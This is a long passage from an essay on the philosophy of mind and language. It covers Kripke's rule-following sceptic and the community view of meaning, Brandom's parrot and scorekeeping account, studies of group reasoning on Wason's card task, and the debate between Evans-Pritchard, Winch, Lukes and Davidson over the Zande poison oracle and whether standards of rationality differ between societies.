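Communities are finite too. No community has added numbers too long for any of its members to read, so its dispositions fit both plus and the redefined quus. Blackburn also imagines a community whose members each understand "plus" differently and have agreed so far only by luck. He calls it "thoroughly Goodmanned", after Nelson Goodman, who invented predicates that work like quus. If the sceptic can ask what makes it true that the woman is following the same rule as yesterday, he can also ask what makes it true that a community's members follow the same rule as one another.

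Blackburn considers whether agreement might itself be the standard of correctness, as it could be in an orchestra. If most players are playing notes from a C major chord, a player who hits a C sharp is wrong by the orchestra's standard, even if there is no other standard for how the piece should go. But judgements don't work like this. If everyone else suddenly started saying that 57 + 68 is 5, a person who still said 125 would not become wrong.

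A defender can reply that Kripke offered agreement as a condition under which we treat one another as following rules, not as the fact that makes her answer correct. Blackburn answers that an individual can then treat herself as following a rule. The woman can regard herself as faithful to what she meant yesterday, and some of her past answers as mistakes. Wright (1984) similarly holds that the community "ultimately fares no better than the would-be private linguist" where objective meaning is concerned.

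Boghossian disputes the claim that our practice of attributing meaning refers to a community. We seem to accept a simpler condition that mentions only Jones, which is that we may say he means plus if he has answered most addition problems so far with their sum. Kripke can't object that the sceptic could reinterpret "sum", since he uses "agreement" in his own account and says that Wittgenstein has to be allowed to use our language. Agreement with me seems to matter only because I can usually add. If I knew I was drunk, I wouldn't require Jones to agree with me before crediting him with understanding addition. Jones can also check his own earlier answers, so a second person isn't needed to judge whether he gave the sum.

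Boghossian adds that even if our practice did refer to a community, this would show only that our language is not solitary. A description of how we actually talk cannot establish Kripke's conclusion that no language could be solitary.

Boghossian also thinks that the concession to the sceptic undermines itself. Saying that a class of sentences does not state facts presupposes that truth is a real property, one that those sentences are not candidates for having. But whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means. If there are no facts about meaning, there are no facts about truth either, so truth cannot be the real property that the view requires.

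Some philosophers avoid this problem by saying that there are facts about meaning, and that these are facts about communities. On Paul Horwich's account, a person means by a word whatever it means in her linguistic community, and the community's dispositions determine that meaning. This helps explain individual errors, since the man who forgets to carry is wrong by his community's standard. It does not help with the problem that dispositions are finite. It also makes it hard to explain how a whole community could be wrong, which was Haugeland's objection to communal norms.

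### Could Robinson Crusoe follow rules?

Blackburn borrows an example from Michael Dummett about a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone on an island since birth. A Rubik's cube washes ashore, and Crusoe learns to solve it on demand, perhaps using diagrams that he has drawn and cannot do without. It seems obvious that he is following rules, although he has never met anyone.

Kripke agrees that we can say Crusoe follows rules. His argument denies this only of a person considered in isolation, whether or not that person is physically alone, and if we think of Crusoe as following rules, "we are taking him into our community". Blackburn objects that this is true of Crusoe only in the sense that it is true of everything we describe. We use our community's criteria to judge that there is a tree on the island, but the tree would be there whatever we thought. Similarly, Crusoe would have had his technique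 even if nobody had ever heard of him.

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who published a book-length reply to Kripke in 1984, argue that rule-following requires a practice, and that a practice requires someone to act in a regular way on many occasions but does not require many people. Blackburn adds that Crusoe need not think that whatever seems right to him is right, because his projects can fail, as when he misreads a diagram and the cube stays scrambled.

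The sceptic can still ask which regularity Crusoe's actions exhibit, and whether Crusoe was trying to get the cube into the state we call solved. But the sceptic can ask the same about two people who solve cubes together, so these questions give no reason to think that company would help answer them.

In *Community Rules*, Kloeg (2013) accepts the community account of meaning but argues that Crusoe can follow rules because he is already a member of the human community. This saves the intuition about Crusoe, but it makes "community" mean much less, since nobody has trained or corrected him. If being human is enough for membership, it is hard to see what membership adds to his skill with the cube, or why an equally skilful non-human on the next island should not count as a member.

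### Answers that do without a community

Blackburn thinks dispositions can survive the finitude objection. A glass is brittle even though there are infinitely many places where it could break, including a rock near Alpha Centauri that it could not reach before it decayed. Similarly, the woman may have a disposition that covers huge sums, because there is an answer she would accept if she repeated her usual procedures often enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian replied in 2015 that the cases differ. The glass could be the same on Alpha Centauri as it is here, but the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add numbers of any length. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion.

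Jared Warren proposed a more elaborate version in 2020. On his view, the answers that count are those she gives stably, after checking and rechecking, in normal situations, where nothing is interfering with her thinking. This excludes mistakes she makes when drunk or exhausted. He deals with huge sums by building complex dispositions out of simple ones, presumably such as adding two digits and carrying. Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu object that her answers in normal situations might be stable and still wrong, if she meant some function like quus. Warren has to exclude this without saying what she means, and it is not clear that he can. Andrea Guardo asks why her careful answers should fix what she means when her dispositions to make mistakes are just as real. These objections are serious, but they don't favour the community, because someone who can't explain why one person's careful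 answers should count will also struggle to explain why the majority's should.

David Lewis suggested that the world helps determine which rule a thinker is following. On his view, adding is more natural than quadding, which contains an exception, and the best interpretation of a thinker assigns the most natural contents that fit the evidence. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. But if Lewis's suggestion works, it works for a solitary creature as well as for a member of society.

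Another group of philosophers thinks that Kripke gave up too quickly on the idea that meaning is basic. Wright's example is a landowner who intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses. Nobody finds it mysterious that this intention covers indefinitely many possible trespassers, and Wright thinks it should be no more mysterious that meaning plus covers indefinitely many sums. He accepts that we need to explain how people know what they mean without working it out from evidence, but Boghossian points out that Kripke has not shown that such an explanation is impossible. Tyler Burge, as Reiland describes his view, also treats representation as basic, and thinks that evolution gave creatures some of their capacities for it. On this view, those capacities require a history of natural selection but no shared practice.

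Some philosophers who treat meaning as basic still give society a role. Miller, following John McDowell, holds that training in a custom enables people to apply a rule without inference. Verheggen develops Davidson's view that thought requires communication with another person, though not shared standards. Brandom explains meaning by norms that people establish in dealing with one another. Each view needs its own argument, because the quus case does not show that other people are necessary.

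### A reasoner that has always been alone

Suppose the animal that hatched alone on an island hides nuts in two places, and later stops searching when it has found as many as it hid in total. We might say that it adds. If Kripke's argument works, nothing about the animal on its own makes it true that it adds rather than quadds, or that it has made a mistake if it stops too soon. The same applies to the claim that it believes there is water behind the rocks.

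But Kripke's reply about Crusoe seems to extend to the animal. If its searches agree closely enough with our sums, we may say that it adds, just as we may say that Crusoe follows rules, and the animal doesn't have to take part in any practice for us to say so. So even if the argument succeeds, it supports less than the membership claim, which requires the reasoner itself to belong to a practice. The stronger claim requires the view that a community's dispositions determine what its members mean, and the finitude objection is strongest against that view.

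The animal's behavior might also fit quus, if it treated any two stores as five nuts whenever either held 57 or more. It would disagree with us about addition, but we could still describe its behavior, because we can define quus and work out its values. On Boghossian's simpler condition, we could attribute that rule to it for the same reason that we attribute addition to Jones. We need a standard that we can state, but we don't have to follow it ourselves.

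Philosophers dispute nearly every step of Kripke's argument, but the step from the individual to the community has the fewest defences. Those who think that dispositions or basic facts about meaning answer the sceptic don't need that step. Blackburn rejects it even though he accepts much of what the sceptic says about individuals. Even if nothing about the animal alone settles what it is doing with its nuts, we need a further reason to think that a second animal would settle it.

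## A parrot that says “red”: Brandom on giving and asking for reasons

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom offers such a reason. He argues that believing something is a kind of social standing, a little like being in debt, and that nobody can have this standing unless others treat them as having it. His is the fullest defence of the membership claim, and he often introduces it by comparing a parrot with a person.

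### What the child has and the parrot lacks

Suppose a parrot has been trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and a four-year-old says the same words about the same things. They may be equally reliable. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom compares the parrot with a thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees, and even with a lump of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others and so sorts them into two kinds. If we say that the child understands her words and the parrot does not, Brandom wants to know what this understanding consists in.

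Brandom answers that the child can make inferences about red things. If someone tells her that a ball is scarlet, she accepts that it is red. She agrees that a red ball is coloured, and she objects if someone calls it green. The parrot does none of this. Brandom thinks that having the concept of red consists in knowing in practice what supports the claim that something is red, what follows from it and what it rules out. On this view, nobody can have only one concept, since each depends on its connections with others.

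The child can infer "The streets will be wet" directly from "It is raining" without knowing any logic. Brandom, following the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, calls this a material inference. He rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that she relies on an unstated premise that if it is raining the streets will be wet. He argues that this credits her with a hidden grasp of logic that explains nothing, because all we observe is that she can tell good inferences from bad ones. Searle also ties valid inference to content, but he starts from the content, whereas Brandom thinks sentences get their content from the inferences.

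The child must master some inferences, but Lo Presti (2020), in *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI*, describes the requirement as modest. A believer can overlook most of what her beliefs commit her to, as long as she keeps track of some of it. A trainer might then teach the parrot to say "That's coloured" after "That's red", and to screech when it hears "That's green". Brandom would still deny that the parrot had the concept of red. Training determines what the bird will do, but an inference can also be correct or incorrect, and the bird does not treat its own responses as either.

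Sellars had drawn a similar line for knowledge in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He considers the "thermometer view", on which "This is green" expresses knowledge if the speaker reliably says it when looking at green things in normal conditions. He agrees that reliability gives the report authority, because other people can infer from it that something green is there. But he thinks the speaker must recognise this authority herself, so she has to know that her saying "This is green" in those conditions is a reliable sign of something green.

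This seems to start a regress. She could learn that she was reliable only from earlier observations, but those would count as knowledge only if she already knew she was reliable. Sellars answers that she can now remember saying "green" in front of green things and use this as evidence of her reliability, even if she did not know at the time that they were green. For Sellars, to say that someone knows something is to place her in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe an episode in her mind.

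Sellars's condition is demanding, since a four-year-old who is always right about colours may not know that lighting matters. Brandom's test for having a concept requires less, because a child needs no view about her own reliability to object when someone calls a red thing "green".

### Keeping score

Brandom describes conversation as a game in which the players keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. Someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment to defend it if anyone gives her good grounds to doubt it. She may also be entitled to the claim because of what she has seen, what she can argue, or what a trustworthy person has told her. In Kibble's *Communication Breakdown?*, commitment corresponds to responsibility, because a speaker must answer for what she says, and entitlement corresponds to authority, because a speaker who is entitled to a claim licenses others to repeat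 it.

Suppose that Ana and Ben are standing near a shop with a scarf in its window. Their friend Cleo listens and keeps score.

| Move | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana looks in the window and says that the scarf is red. | Committed to its being red, and so to its being coloured and not green. Entitled, because Cleo trusts her eyesight. | Committed to nothing so far. Entitled to repeat the claim on Ana's word. |
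| Ben, who can't see the scarf, says it is not the one his mother ordered, since she ordered a green one. | As before. | Committed to the scarf's being red, to his mother's having ordered a green one, and to his conclusion. Entitled to all of this: he has Ana's word for the colour, and he placed the order himself. |
| Ben notices a red lamp above the window and asks Ana how she can tell. | Still committed to the scarf's being red, but not entitled to it until she answers. | Also committed to there being a red lamp, and entitled to that because he sees it. Still committed to the rest, but no longer entitled to the colour or to his conclusion. |
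| Ana answers that she saw the scarf in daylight this morning. | Also committed to having seen it then. Entitled to that and, once more, to its being red. | Entitled again to the colour and to his conclusion. |
| Ben goes in, reads the label and says that the scarf is green. | Still committed to its being red. Her entitlement is in doubt, because Ben has evidence against her. | Committed both to its being red and to its being green. Entitled to neither, nor to his conclusion, until he takes one of them back. |

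Ben's question about the lamp counts as a challenge because he gives a reason for it. Brandom thinks doubts sometimes need justifying too, so a player could not remove everyone else's entitlements just by answering every remark with "How do you know?"

The table records only Cleo's score. Ana and Ben each keep their own score of all three speakers, and the scores can differ. If Cleo also believes that Ben's mother ordered a green scarf, she will hold that Ana's first remark already committed Ana to the claim that the scarf is not the one his mother ordered, even though Ana had never heard of the order. *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, Brandom's reply to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, describes this as keeping two sets of books on each speaker. One lists what the speaker takes herself to be committed to, and the other lists what she is really committed to, given the facts as the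 scorekeeper sees them.

### Why nobody can keep score alone

On Brandom's account, commitments and entitlements exist because people treat one another as having them. Lauer (2009) explains in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism* that undertaking a commitment means licensing others to attribute it to you. Searle said something similar about boundaries and banknotes, but he explained their status by people's beliefs, whereas Brandom thinks beliefs are themselves statuses of this kind.

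One argument for making these statuses social is that if Ana alone decided what her claim about the scarf committed her to, she could never be committed to anything she refused to acknowledge, so the claim would not bind her. Another argument concerns what it is for a claim to be about something. To learn from Ana, Cleo has to connect Ana's words with things Cleo knows under other descriptions. If Cleo knows the scarf is a present for her, she can say that Ana thinks the present is red, even if Ana doesn't know it is a present. Brandom holds that claims are about things because people can move between one another's points of view in this way, which requires at least two points of view.

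Brandom therefore says that original intentionality, the kind that a shopping list lacks, belongs to communities and not to individuals. Ana's thoughts are about scarves because she takes part in a practice in which she and others keep score, not because of anything in her head alone. Nobody outside the practice has to supply their content. Ana really does have beliefs, but she has them by taking part in the practice, as a footballer has goals by taking part in a game.

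Blackburn's Robinson Crusoe, alone with his Rubik's cube, is the hard case for both arguments, because he can see from a cube that stays scrambled that he has made a mistake. Brandom agrees that people can learn through perception and action that their commitments conflict. But he holds that authority is always social, so even facts have authority over what we say only because our practices give it to them. Brandom's conclusion depends on this premise, and someone who thinks an unsolved cube is enough to make Crusoe wrong will reject it.

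### The first scorekeepers

If having beliefs requires other people to keep score, it is hard to see how anyone could have started having them. To treat Ana as committed, Cleo seems to need a belief about Ana, but Cleo can have beliefs only if someone is already keeping score on her. According to Lauer, Brandom's account succeeds only if it avoids this circle by describing the practice without assuming that its participants already have thoughts.

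Brandom replies that people treat someone as committed in how they act before they do so in thought. For example, a group without language might drive away anyone who takes food from a shared store without having added to it. But a bully also drives others away from food, and his victims have broken no rule. To distinguish the two cases, we have to say that the group treats the thief as deserving to be driven away, which brings in a norm again. Brandom accepts this, since he doesn't claim to explain norms in non-normative terms.

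Lauer defends Brandom by giving him a more modest aim. Just as one can say what counts as a proper serve without playing tennis, Brandom tries to say, without translating anyone's claims, what people must do to count as making claims. Lauer still thinks the account does not meet the condition at the point where Brandom says it does. On Lauer's reading, we have to accept both the perspective of a participant who interprets other people and that of an observer who describes their behaviour from outside, and neither can replace the other.

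Lo Presti notes that philosophers in this tradition leave the origin of the practice to evolutionary biology. That seems reasonable if scorekeeping could emerge gradually, since there need not have been a first scorekeeper, just as there was no first speaker of French. But if we can recognise the earliest scorekeepers only by interpreting them, an interpreter might also attribute beliefs to the solitary animal on its island. Brandom can reply that the animal doesn't keep score on anyone. Taking part in the practice involves more than having others assess you, because readers can also assess the meaning of a book's text, which, as Lauer says, has no meaning for the book.

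Habermas suspected that Brandom's own account loses sight of this. He objected that Brandom's interpreter is like a member of the public assessing a speaker, rather than someone the speaker is talking to, who owes her an answer. Brandom admits that the objection is largely fair, but points out that players can challenge one another and that anyone who attributes commitments can also undertake them.

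### How everyone can be wrong

Brandom also has to answer Haugeland's objection that a whole community can be wrong. With some norms, this is impossible. As Lauer says, if everyone agrees on how to do a folk dance, then that is how to do it. But everyone might always have agreed on a claim about the world and still been wrong.

Brandom can allow for this because nobody in his game keeps an official score. Suppose everyone in a society thinks whales are fish. By our score, anyone there who calls an animal a whale is committed to its being a mammal, even though they would all deny it. They can draw the same distinction between what their ancestors were committed to and what they accepted, and suspect that their descendants will draw it about them. Brandom concludes that our words commit us to more than we know, and that what follows from a claim doesn't depend on what most people, or even everyone,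 thinks follows from it. He can therefore defend the membership claim without accepting relativity.

One might object that our score is only one among others. Brandom agrees that whales were mammals before anyone kept score, since there have always been facts, even when nobody used concepts. He claims only that our practices explain what it is for facts to have authority over what we say, and he admits that people may dispute whether this is enough objectivity. It is less clear that he can explain what made that society's word mean "whale", since the quus problem seems to arise for a group of scorekeepers as much as for one speaker.

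### Cats, infants and Martians

In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Brandom distinguishes sentience, which is being awake and aware, from sapience, which is understanding. Cats share sentience with us, while thermostats and land mines have neither. But on his account, a cat waiting at a mousehole does not believe in the full sense that there is a mouse inside. We can talk as if it did, just as we can say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer. On Lauer's version of the test, a being has intentionality in the full sense only if we cannot make sense of what it does without talking about beliefs and desires. Whether cats pass depends on how much of their behaviour we can explain in other ways.

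Infants are a more awkward case, because they become scorekeepers. Sellars thinks that a child who is learning to talk has sensations of red but is not aware of anything as red until she has learned a language, so her first correct uses of the word only resemble later reports. He warns against picturing her as one of us in a strange forest on a dark night, who already knows what trees and paths are but can't see them well. A defender of Brandom could add that adults treat her as making claims before she can, and that she gradually becomes answerable for what she says by learning to give reasons for it. But if she learns from correction, she presumably has to notice what she did and how the adult reacted. Someone who thinks that beliefs are inner representations will say that she already has beliefs.

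Non-humans could in principle play the game too, and Lo Presti mentions dolphins and Martians as possible players. The Martians could play without joining our practice or accepting our institutions, provided they held one another to account in a practice of their own. On Lauer's reading, an observer could work out from the structure of their behaviour that they were making claims, without being able to say what any of the claims meant. The observer could then know that the Martians had reasons, but not what they were.

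One can also accept everything Brandom says about the parrot and draw a narrower conclusion. Claims that someone can ask you to justify may well depend on a practice of justification. But the parrot example does not show that all beliefs depend on such a practice, because a bird that merely repeats a sound may have beliefs that the sound does not express.

### Groups and the four-card problem

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved so that people could exchange reasons, by justifying themselves and assessing what others say. This claim about human evolution sounds like Brandom's view. If Mercier and Sperber are right, people should reason better in discussion than alone.

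Psychologists often test this with a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The participant has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. There is no need to turn over the 4, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number.

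*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) reports that about 9% of people solve this alone, while a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil found 70% correct answers when people worked in groups. Later experiments found smaller differences, of 9% alone against 50% in groups and 20% against 63%.

*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) is the largest collection of such discussions. In 500 online groups, participants first chose their cards alone, then discussed the problem by text chat and chose again. About 11% were right before the discussion and 33% after it. *What makes you change your mind?* (2022) reports that in 43.8% of the groups where at least one person ended up with the right answer, nobody had started with it, so participants were not always copying a member who already knew it.

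But discussion does not always help. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, re-examined 100 of these groups and found that 11% agreed unanimously on the right cards and 13% on the wrong ones. These figures count people who never posted, which lowers the rate of agreement. Massolo and colleagues also gave 239 Argentinian students short arguments to assess, either alone or in groups of three to five. Groups recognised valid arguments 81% of the time, compared with 68% for individuals. They were no better at spotting invalid arguments, and did worse than individuals when an invalid argument had a believable conclusion. Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, found that groups still did better overall when the arguments were about abortion.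 However, the groups' answers fitted majority voting better than a model in which one correct member is enough to persuade the rest.

These results give Mercier and Sperber some support, but they don't show that reasoning consists in taking part in a social practice. A capacity can have a social function and still belong to an individual. The whites of human eyes may have evolved to help others see where we are looking, but a castaway still has them. Some participants also solved the card problem alone, and the groups that agreed on the wrong cards were still wrong, so their agreement did not determine the correct answer.

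Brandom could reply that everyone in these experiments, including those who worked alone, had grown up giving and asking for reasons. Solitary reasoning might be an internal version of what they first learned to do with others. The experiments can't rule this out, because they compare people in groups with people on their own and include no creatures that have never exchanged reasons. But Mercier and Sperber's theory fits badly with the membership claim, because if our ancestors began to argue in order to change one another's minds, they already had beliefs.

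## The Zande poison oracle: do standards of rationality differ between societies?

The groups that agreed on the wrong cards in Wason's puzzle were wrong by a standard of logic that most members would probably have accepted once someone explained it. According to the relativity claim, each society sets its own standard of rationality, so people from different societies may have no standard in common. Philosophers have often tested this claim on the Azande, a people of Central Africa who used to settle serious disputes by poisoning chickens. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them in the late 1920s and described their beliefs in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937).

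### Asking the poison

The Azande blamed deaths on witches. According to Evans-Pritchard, witchcraft made the Azande angry rather than awestruck, and anyone might turn out to be a witch, including oneself. When someone died, the relatives privately asked a poison oracle, called *benge*, who was responsible. Eva Gillies, in her introduction to the abridged edition of Evans-Pritchard's book (in Portuguese, *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande*, 2005), explains that if the prince's own oracle confirmed the name, nobody could dispute it, and the witch owed compensation. The oracle also decided cases of adultery, so an accused man's best defence was to ask for a consultation himself. The final appeal was to the king's oracle, although it worked in the same way as all the others, as *Spiders In and Out of Court* points out.

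The poison was a red powder from a forest creeper. An operator mixed it with water and squeezed the liquid into the beak of a small fowl. A photograph in the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* shows him at work while the questioner sits nearby and talks to the poison. The questioner might tell it to kill the fowl if a certain man had committed adultery, and to spare the bird if he had not. Some fowls died in convulsions, others recovered, and a few seemed unaffected. Evans-Pritchard took a sample to England, where chemical analysis showed it resembled strychnine.

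A verdict required two tests, each on a different fowl. In the second test, the questioner reversed the meaning of the outcomes. If the first fowl had died, for example, he told the poison to spare the second if the first answer was true. The verdict stood only if one fowl died and the other lived, because otherwise the two answers contradicted each other.

Conflicting answers must have been common. If the poison kills a fraction *p* of fowls whatever the question, the two answers conflict with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is at least one half. The Azande could explain a conflict by supposing that someone had gathered the wrong creeper or broken a taboo, or that a witch had spoiled the poison. Hanson (1970), in *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology*, observes that such explanations protected the general belief in oracles from contrary evidence. That belief has outlasted the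 poison oracle. According to *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic*, the Azande lost *benge* and turned to a neighbouring people's oracle, in which the operator cuts a chicken's throat and the place and position of the carcass determine the verdict.

### A clan of witches

The Azande also believed that witchcraft was a substance in the witch's belly, that a post-mortem could reveal it, and that men inherited it from their fathers. The members of a Zande clan are related through the male line. Suppose a man has the substance if and only if his father had it. Then either all the men in a clan are witches or none are. If post-mortems find the substance in one man of the clan but not in another, it follows that every man in the clan both is and is not a witch.

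Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept that whole clans were witches. In practice they suspected only a witch's close paternal relatives. The relatives could also reply that the witch was a bastard and so did not belong to their clan. Evans-Pritchard thought that the Azande did not perceive the contradiction as Europeans do, because they had no theoretical interest in the subject and nothing in daily life forced them to confront the problem.

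This is weak evidence that they reasoned by a different logic. A man who calls his cousin a bastard to clear himself relies on the principle that witchcraft is inherited, and he assumes that he cannot both be and not be a witch. It is also not unusual to accept each step of an argument and reject the conclusion. Most people agree that losing one hair never makes a man bald, but they do not infer that nobody can go bald.

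### Winch's objection

Evans-Pritchard judged the Azande by the standards of science. He wrote that witches as the Azande conceive them cannot exist, and that Zande ideas about witchcraft do not agree with reality. The British philosopher Peter Winch criticised this approach in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964). He argued that people learn to distinguish the real from the unreal as they learn a language, and that they draw the distinction differently in different parts of life. For example, he thought the question of whether God is real belongs to religious uses of language and could not be answered by an experiment.

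Winch made a similar point about the contradiction. He thought the Azande do not use their notions of witchcraft as a quasi-scientific theory of the world, so a European who presses those notions until they contradict one another misunderstands what kind of notions they are. Someone who complained that "many hands make light work" is inconsistent with "too many cooks spoil the broth" might be making the same mistake. People who use both proverbs are not irrational, because they do not offer them as parts of a theory. Winch suggested that Zande magical rites express an attitude to misfortune and give people a way to go on living with one another after it.

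Winch's view is less relativistic than it sounds. He thought that giving up the idea that beliefs must be checkable against something independent would lead to an extreme and paradoxical relativism. He also accepted that we could not understand a form of rationality that ignored the demand for consistency. But he denied that we can learn from this demand what counts as consistent in a given society. To find that out, we have to study how people there live.

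Mounce (1973), in an article also called *Understanding a Primitive Society*, accepts Winch's point about scientific standards but replies that it shows only that Zande magic *may* make sense. The poison oracle is a hard case for Winch, whatever is true of other rites. Someone who asks who killed his brother, and then checks the answer on a second fowl, seems to want to know what actually happened. If the answers conflict, he accepts neither. The practice itself therefore requires consistency, and an observer who mentions this is not importing a foreign standard. Winch could still be right about the clans, since nobody had to decide whether a whole clan were witches.

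### What we need to share with the Azande

The British sociologist Steven Lukes thought that Winch had failed to distinguish two kinds of standard. In *Some problems about rationality* (Lukes, 1967), he argued that some standards depend on context, while others, truth and basic logic, are universal. If the members of a society did not distinguish truth from falsity, we could not agree with them about which object they were pointing at. If they did not see that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, they could not infer anything or tell one another anything. We would then have no grounds for saying that they had a language or any beliefs. On this argument, the claim that the Azande believe in witches but share none of our logic undermines itself, because we could not find out what they believe unless they shared some of it.

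According to Lukes, context determines much else, including what counts as a good reason for a belief and which beliefs belong together. He discusses the Nuer, another people Evans-Pritchard studied, who say that twins are birds. The Nuer know that twins are men and women, but they associate both twins and birds with Spirit, and an observer who does not know this will miss the point of the remark. Lukes accepts that particular beliefs may violate logic, and claims only that a society must respect it in general.

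Some relativists hold that logic varies between societies. *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (2011) describes how they use the clan argument as evidence that the Azande follow a non-classical logic, one that allows some contradictions. But even such a logic has to rule out some combinations of beliefs, or nobody could say what a person who used it believed. So societies could differ in their logic and still have much in common.

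### Interpreting someone from scratch

Lukes's claim is about what we must find once we understand a language. Donald Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand one without a dictionary or a bilingual speaker, a task he called radical interpretation. The task is difficult because we need to know what people mean to find out what they believe, and vice versa.

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, illustrates this with ketches and yawls, two kinds of sailing boat that differ in the position of the smaller mast. A ketch sails past, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or he may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible, because we then credit him with a sensible belief about the boat.

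Interpreting a whole language works on the same principle. With a Zande speaker, it might go roughly like this:

1. The interpreter finds out which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances. She can often tell that he accepts a sentence before she knows what it means.
2. She assumes that he is mostly right, as far as she can judge. If he accepts a certain sentence when the fowl dies and rejects it when the fowl lives, she guesses that it means the fowl has died.
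3. She looks for words that affect sentences in a regular way. If adding a particle to a sentence he accepts gives one he rejects, and the reverse, she reads the particle as "not".
4. She builds a theory that states, for every sentence of his language, the conditions under which it is true.
5. She revises the theory where it credits him with strange mistakes, but keeps the mistakes she can explain, such as those due to poor light or to what his elders taught him.

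The assumption in the second step is the principle of charity. Davidson writes that "charity is forced on us", because an interpreter cannot start without it. If the speaker might believe anything, then any sentence he accepts might mean anything. The interpreter can still conclude that the speaker is wrong about witches, but only if she has understood him when he talks about men, fathers and death, and she can do that only if he is mostly right about them.

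### Could a whole way of thinking be different?

Davidson uses this account to argue against the idea that people might think with a wholly different conceptual scheme, or system of concepts. He assumes that speakers share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. People with a wholly different scheme would then have a language we couldn't translate any significant part of, and he asks what would make it a language.

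Davidson rejects two accounts of what a conceptual scheme does. The first is that it organises the world, or experience. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and if we could say which things an alien language arranges, we could translate that much of it. The second is that a scheme fits the evidence. Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He thinks we can't make sense of this, because we don't understand truth independently of translation. When we say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, we explain what it takes for the sentence to be true by translating it.

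Someone might try to get round this with a series of languages, in which we could translate Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us they were, we would have reason to wonder whether we had understood them.

Davidson also considers languages that we can translate only in part. We can describe how their speakers differ from us only against a background of agreement, and no evidence can force us to say that they have different concepts rather than different opinions. Davidson thinks that if we cannot make sense of conceptual schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same either, so he does not conclude that everyone shares one scheme.

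The step from truth to translation is the most doubtful part of the argument. Suppose some strangers exchange sounds and then build a ship together, each doing a different part. We would have good evidence that they were talking, even if we never translated a word. Lauer's reading of Brandom allows the same for Martians. An alien scheme might also exist even if we could never recognise it. Davidson can reject this possibility because he is an interpretivist, but people who think of beliefs as inner representations don't have that reason.

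Davidson's standard is shared, but no society sets it. The parties who share it are the interpreter and the person she interprets. An English anthropologist and a Zande farmer may have no institutions in common, but if they interpret each other, each must find the other largely consistent and right. Neither could make a contradiction acceptable by persuading their neighbours to accept it. The argument therefore counts against the relativity claim without supporting the membership claim as Brandom understands it, because being interpretable does not require belonging to a practice in which people hold one another to account. (Davidson did deny that animals without language have beliefs, but he needed further arguments for that.)

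### Charity or humanity

Ernest Gellner, a philosopher and anthropologist whom Lukes quotes, warned that anthropologists who always look for a sensible reading will conclude that no society has absurd beliefs, whatever people there actually think. They will also fail to notice that absurd beliefs can have a social role. For instance, a very charitable interpreter might decide that the Zande word for "witch" means "someone whom the neighbours resent". Many Zande statements about witches would then be true, but it would be hard to explain why anyone looks for witchcraft in a dead man's belly.

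In 1973 the American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead. Under this principle, an interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that are connected with one another and with the world in much the same way as her own. Lukes (2000) summarises it in *Different cultures, different rationalities?* as the rule that we should count people right unless we cannot explain their being right or can better explain their being wrong. If we had grown up among people who all trusted the oracle, we would probably have believed in witches, so it is reasonable to attribute that false belief to the Azande. Davidson's charity also allows for mistakes that we can explain, so the two principles often lead to the same interpretation. But the aim of charity is agreement, while the aim of humanity is to attribute beliefs that we can understand someone having.

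Lukes had once recommended both principles to anthropologists, but he changed his mind because of a dispute about Captain Cook. Cook reached Hawaii in late 1778, during a festival for the return of the god Lono, and the Hawaiians included him in its rituals. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that they took him for a form of Lono. Gananath Obeyesekere, a Sri Lankan anthropologist, thought this was a European myth. He argued that the Hawaiians could tell that Cook did not look Polynesian or speak their language, and knew that he came from Britain. Sahlins answered that Lono was supposed to come from beyond the horizon, so being foreign did not count against Cook.

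Lukes thinks that Obeyesekere, like a follower of Davidson, was too quick to turn a strange belief into a familiar one. He recommends studying the whole culture in which a belief occurs, but he rejects Sahlins's slogan, "Different cultures, different rationalities", because Sahlins gives no reason to think the Hawaiians could not draw inferences or recognise a man when they saw one. Sahlins himself wrote that Cook was no less Cook for being a manifestation of the god. Charity may therefore be poor advice for interpreting particular beliefs, even if no interpretation could succeed without much agreement.

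### Standards that differ in part, and standards that differ throughout

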